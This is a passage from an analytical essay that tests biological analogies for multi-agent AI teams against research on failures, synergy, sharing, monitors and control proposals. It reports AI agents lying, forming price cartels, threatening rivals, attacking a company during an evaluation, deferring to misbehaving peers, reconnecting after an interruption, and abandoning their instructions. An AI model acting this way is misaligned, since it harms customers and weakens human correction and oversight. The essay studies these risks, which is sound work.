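Levin's supporters could reply that a shared database resembles a gap junction more than a letter does. A language model reads its instructions, its own notes and other agents' notes as one stream of text, and it may adopt a note without identifying who wrote it. That would make AI teams more like cells, but also expose them to false alarms from a faulty member.

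### Agents that do not reproduce

A subagent typically stops when its task is finished and leaves no altered copies of itself, so it gains no evolutionary advantage by neglecting the team. Most AI teams therefore don't have the problem that bodies evolved enforcement to solve. They can contain faulty agents, but those agents don't multiply the way tumour cells do.

This would change if agents copied themselves with variations. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is a variant that makes 1% more copies per round than the rest. Its descendants would make up half the population after about 694 rounds, which is a month if each round takes an hour. A check that removed 1% of the variant's copies every round would stop the spread.

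Training already works somewhat like selection, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Anderson cites Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI models run competing businesses. Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in the test. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and when it left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anderson also warns that rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a joint task could encourage free-riding and false claims of credit. Evolutionary biologists would expect the same of cells that compete within a body.

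Enforcement carries over to AI better than shared genes do. A body can kill a suspicious cell because it has trillions of others, and people can stop an AI subagent and start another with little loss. In the team of 1,000 agents that Zhang and colleagues describe, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed each action. These checks, like an immune system, worked without the agents' consent.

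But some collectives will include people, who are not expendable. Kate Larson, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, defines a team as a coalition that acts for the good of the group, sometimes at its members' expense (*Evolutionary biology offers new perspectives on designing AI*). Such sacrifices may be acceptable when the members are copies of a program. A person on such a team needs rights that cells do not have and that the team cannot override for its own benefit.

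### Failures that give no signal

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of AI agent teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. In an early version of the study, about 42% of failures came from system design, 37% from misalignment between agents and 21% from poor checking of results. "Misalignment" here includes agents ignoring or withholding information, even when they share a goal. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the dataset now covers 1,642 records from seven software frameworks.

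The models in this study, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are far behind current ones, so its failure rates are out of date. Its categories of failure are more durable, because a stronger model can still receive a badly divided task or unchecked work.

Silent failures also create a problem for any design based on homeostasis. In *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures were silent, meaning that the team finished normally and gave a plausible but unusable answer. A salamander's stump can respond to an injury because the injury changes the signals its cells receive. A plausible wrong answer produces no such signal, so connecting the agents more closely would not by itself help them correct it.

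The 1,000-agent team had an excellent error signal because the proof-checking language Lean verified every step. One lead and 999 helpers received 60 statements to prove, 47 smaller results from an earlier version of the proof, and a one-sentence sketch of the approach. They finished in 28.7 hours. Dozens of agents and a researcher had spent 11 days on the earlier version, generating three times as much text and producing a proof seven times as long.

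A shared record of progress probably matters too. In the first attempts at the earlier proof, agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Moving to a platform that showed which statements still needed proof solved this. The new team used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes.

This is much like the simulated embryo in which every cell carries a table of the finished body, because any agent could look up the goal. It is a weaker parallel to Levin's theory, in which no cell has a description of a finger. The experiment also provides little evidence about loyalty, because Zhang and colleagues gave no agent a reason to work against the others. They also did not run the same model without the database, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from sharing.

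### Measuring whether a team is more than its members

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether a group of agents forms an integrated whole. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know the size of their group, and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low.

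If all ten agents always make the same guess, the sum of their guesses is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 247. They can reach it if seven guess 25 and three guess 24. The agents therefore have to take on different roles without discussing them.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents carry together but none carries alone. For example, if two switches control one light, knowing the position of one switch does not reveal whether the light is on, but knowing both does. One of the tests calculates

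S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess (measured from an equal share of the target), t is the round, and I is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. A positive S means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do. The test can miss synergy when agents carry the same information. If ten agents all carry the same 0.1 bit, the formula subtracts 1 bit, although together they supply only 0.1 bit.

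Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The first gave agents plain instructions, the second gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation and personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Synergy appeared in all three conditions, but only the third produced groups with both stable roles and guesses that jointly predicted the group's next error.

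Yet the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often the groups found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy, the information that agents have in common, predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had more of both. Similarly, in Kaufmann's simulation of two searchers, modelling the partner was not enough to improve the group's performance. In preliminary tests, Riedl found that each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so the odds for a group of 15 were about 37% of those for a group of three.

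*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests of this kind for any claim that a team is more than the sum of its parts. They would help check whether an AI team has become a larger agent. But no agent in Riedl's game could gain by cheating, so a high score does not show that a group would withstand a defector.

### When sharing helps and when it harms

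Anthropic's experiments do not show a simple relationship between how much AI agents share and how well they serve their team. If cells cooperate because they share signals, the analogy might suggest that agents would serve their team better by sharing more.

In one of them, a team of 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The team found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Independent agents, each assigned to part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, so the team found about three times as many per token. But roughly half of the team's discoveries were outside the core code that the independent agents were restricted to, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient. The team's main advantage may have been its freedom to choose where to look, which did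 not come from the forum.

Anthropic also asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their changes into the common program, and the share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided a steep drop by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked extensively on shared files and still merged most of its changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

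Discussion can make a group less accurate than random guessing. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split between individuals. Across 400 trials per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The weaker groups based their choices on the facts everyone already knew.

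*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar cases in forecasting. In one, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. In another, a chain of agents reached a confident forecast because later agents did not check the evidence from earlier ones.

Trusting each other more would help agents with this problem but make them easier to deceive. In another Anthropic test, an agent had to choose between routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. To do well on both tests, agents must know which others to trust and on which subjects. Anonymous signals would remove that information. Cells can manage without it because they are clones of one another, so a gene that made them deceive each other would have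 little selective advantage.

Bad aims can also spread. Anderson discusses an incident in which a group of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. One agent reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it". OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinator made them more willing to defer to other agents. This complicates the analogy, because a good cell also defers to the group.

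Anderson treats the incident as limited evidence, because the agents that joined in may already have been looking for ways to cheat. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and others, which found that the spread of misaligned behaviour between agents is currently easy to limit.

### A cohesive team can be bad for people

Cartels are a clear counterexample to the premise that a whole is good for people if its parts serve it. Anthropic put three to eight agents with the same costs in a market, where each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not talk, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

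Suppose the goods cost 10 to supply, and 100 customers each buy one. Competition would push the price towards 10. If the sellers keep it at 16 and the customers still buy, the sellers gain 600 at the customers' expense. The sellers serve their group very well, and the group is held together by prices, the same mechanism that Lyons and colleagues want to use to align AI with people. Lyons and colleagues could reply that the customers' loss is an externality, and that a better market would make the sellers respond to it. But then the benefit to people depends on whose losses the agents respond to, not on how well the agents coordinate.

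Agents can also settle a conflict peacefully without involving people. In several of the translation runs, copies of Mythos 5 ended their conflict by arranging their own contest between the programming languages. The losers accepted the result and gave up their original instructions.

Levin warns in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* that when a society absorbs individuals too completely, "the goals of the whole diverge sharply from those of the parts". The members become as disposable as the skin cells a person sheds. Levin proposes looking for "optimal binding policies", which would give a group the benefits of acting together while protecting its members' freedom and well-being. He adds that evolution's ways of binding cells may not be the ones we want for societies.

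This answer is sensible, but it gives up much of the analogy. Bodies show how to make parts serve a whole, and they routinely sacrifice those parts. Softmax hopes to bring humans into the same relationship as its agents, but membership alone is not enough protection, since skin cells belong to the body that sheds them. People outside the collective have even less protection, because none of the mechanisms that bind its members gives any weight to outsiders' interests.

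Researchers who do not start from biology have similar worries. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond and others (2025), which Anderson quotes, warns that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can fail to accept correction from people even when each agent accepts it.

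A team of AI agents that compensated for lost parts, as a regenerating worm does, would be reliable but harder to stop. The OpenAI agents resumed contact with each other after the company had unknowingly interrupted it.

Tomašev and colleagues consider a collective whose combined abilities match a human's across all tasks, although no single agent's do. They think it could emerge gradually, without anyone recognising it. It might also employ people for narrow jobs while setting the objectives itself. They propose confining such agents to controlled markets and requiring human approval before their outputs affect the outside world. They would also add monitoring, regulation and safety requirements for each agent. These layers work well together only if they do not all fail for the same reason, as they might when the monitors and the agents are copies of one model.

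A cohesive team is easier for people to direct because it reliably follows one goal instead of fighting over several. But cohesion helps a team achieve a harmful goal just as well as a good one.

### Experiments that would test the analogy directly

None of these experiments varied the mechanisms that are supposed to keep cells together. A researcher could vary them by training teams that differ only in how their members are linked. Members could have no link, exchange signed messages, exchange the same messages unsigned, or pass internal states directly from one model to another. One agent in each team would earn a private reward for an action that damages the shared result. If Levin is right about anonymous signals, this agent should cheat less as the links become closer. If common interests and enforcement matter more, closer links alone should mainly spread its false signals, while a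 shared reward or the removal of cheats should improve the result whatever the link.

The theory of cancer as a smaller self also predicts that an agent that loses contact with its team should fall back on a narrower goal, then return to the team's goal once it is reconnected. Any agent does worse when it lacks information, so the comparison group should keep receiving messages of the same length but with irrelevant content.

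Anthropic's experiment on conflict between translators could be extended to test whether shared weights work like shared genes. The original runs used only identical copies of a model. Researchers could compare these with mixed groups of equally capable models, giving half the groups of each kind a common task and the other half conflicting tasks. If weights work like genes, identical copies should stop working against each other sooner than mixed groups, even when their tasks conflict.

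Each of these experiments should also record what happens to real or simulated people inside and outside the team. For example, researchers could offer the team a larger reward for an action that harms a customer or a human member. If cohesion is good for people in itself, the most cohesive teams should refuse most often.
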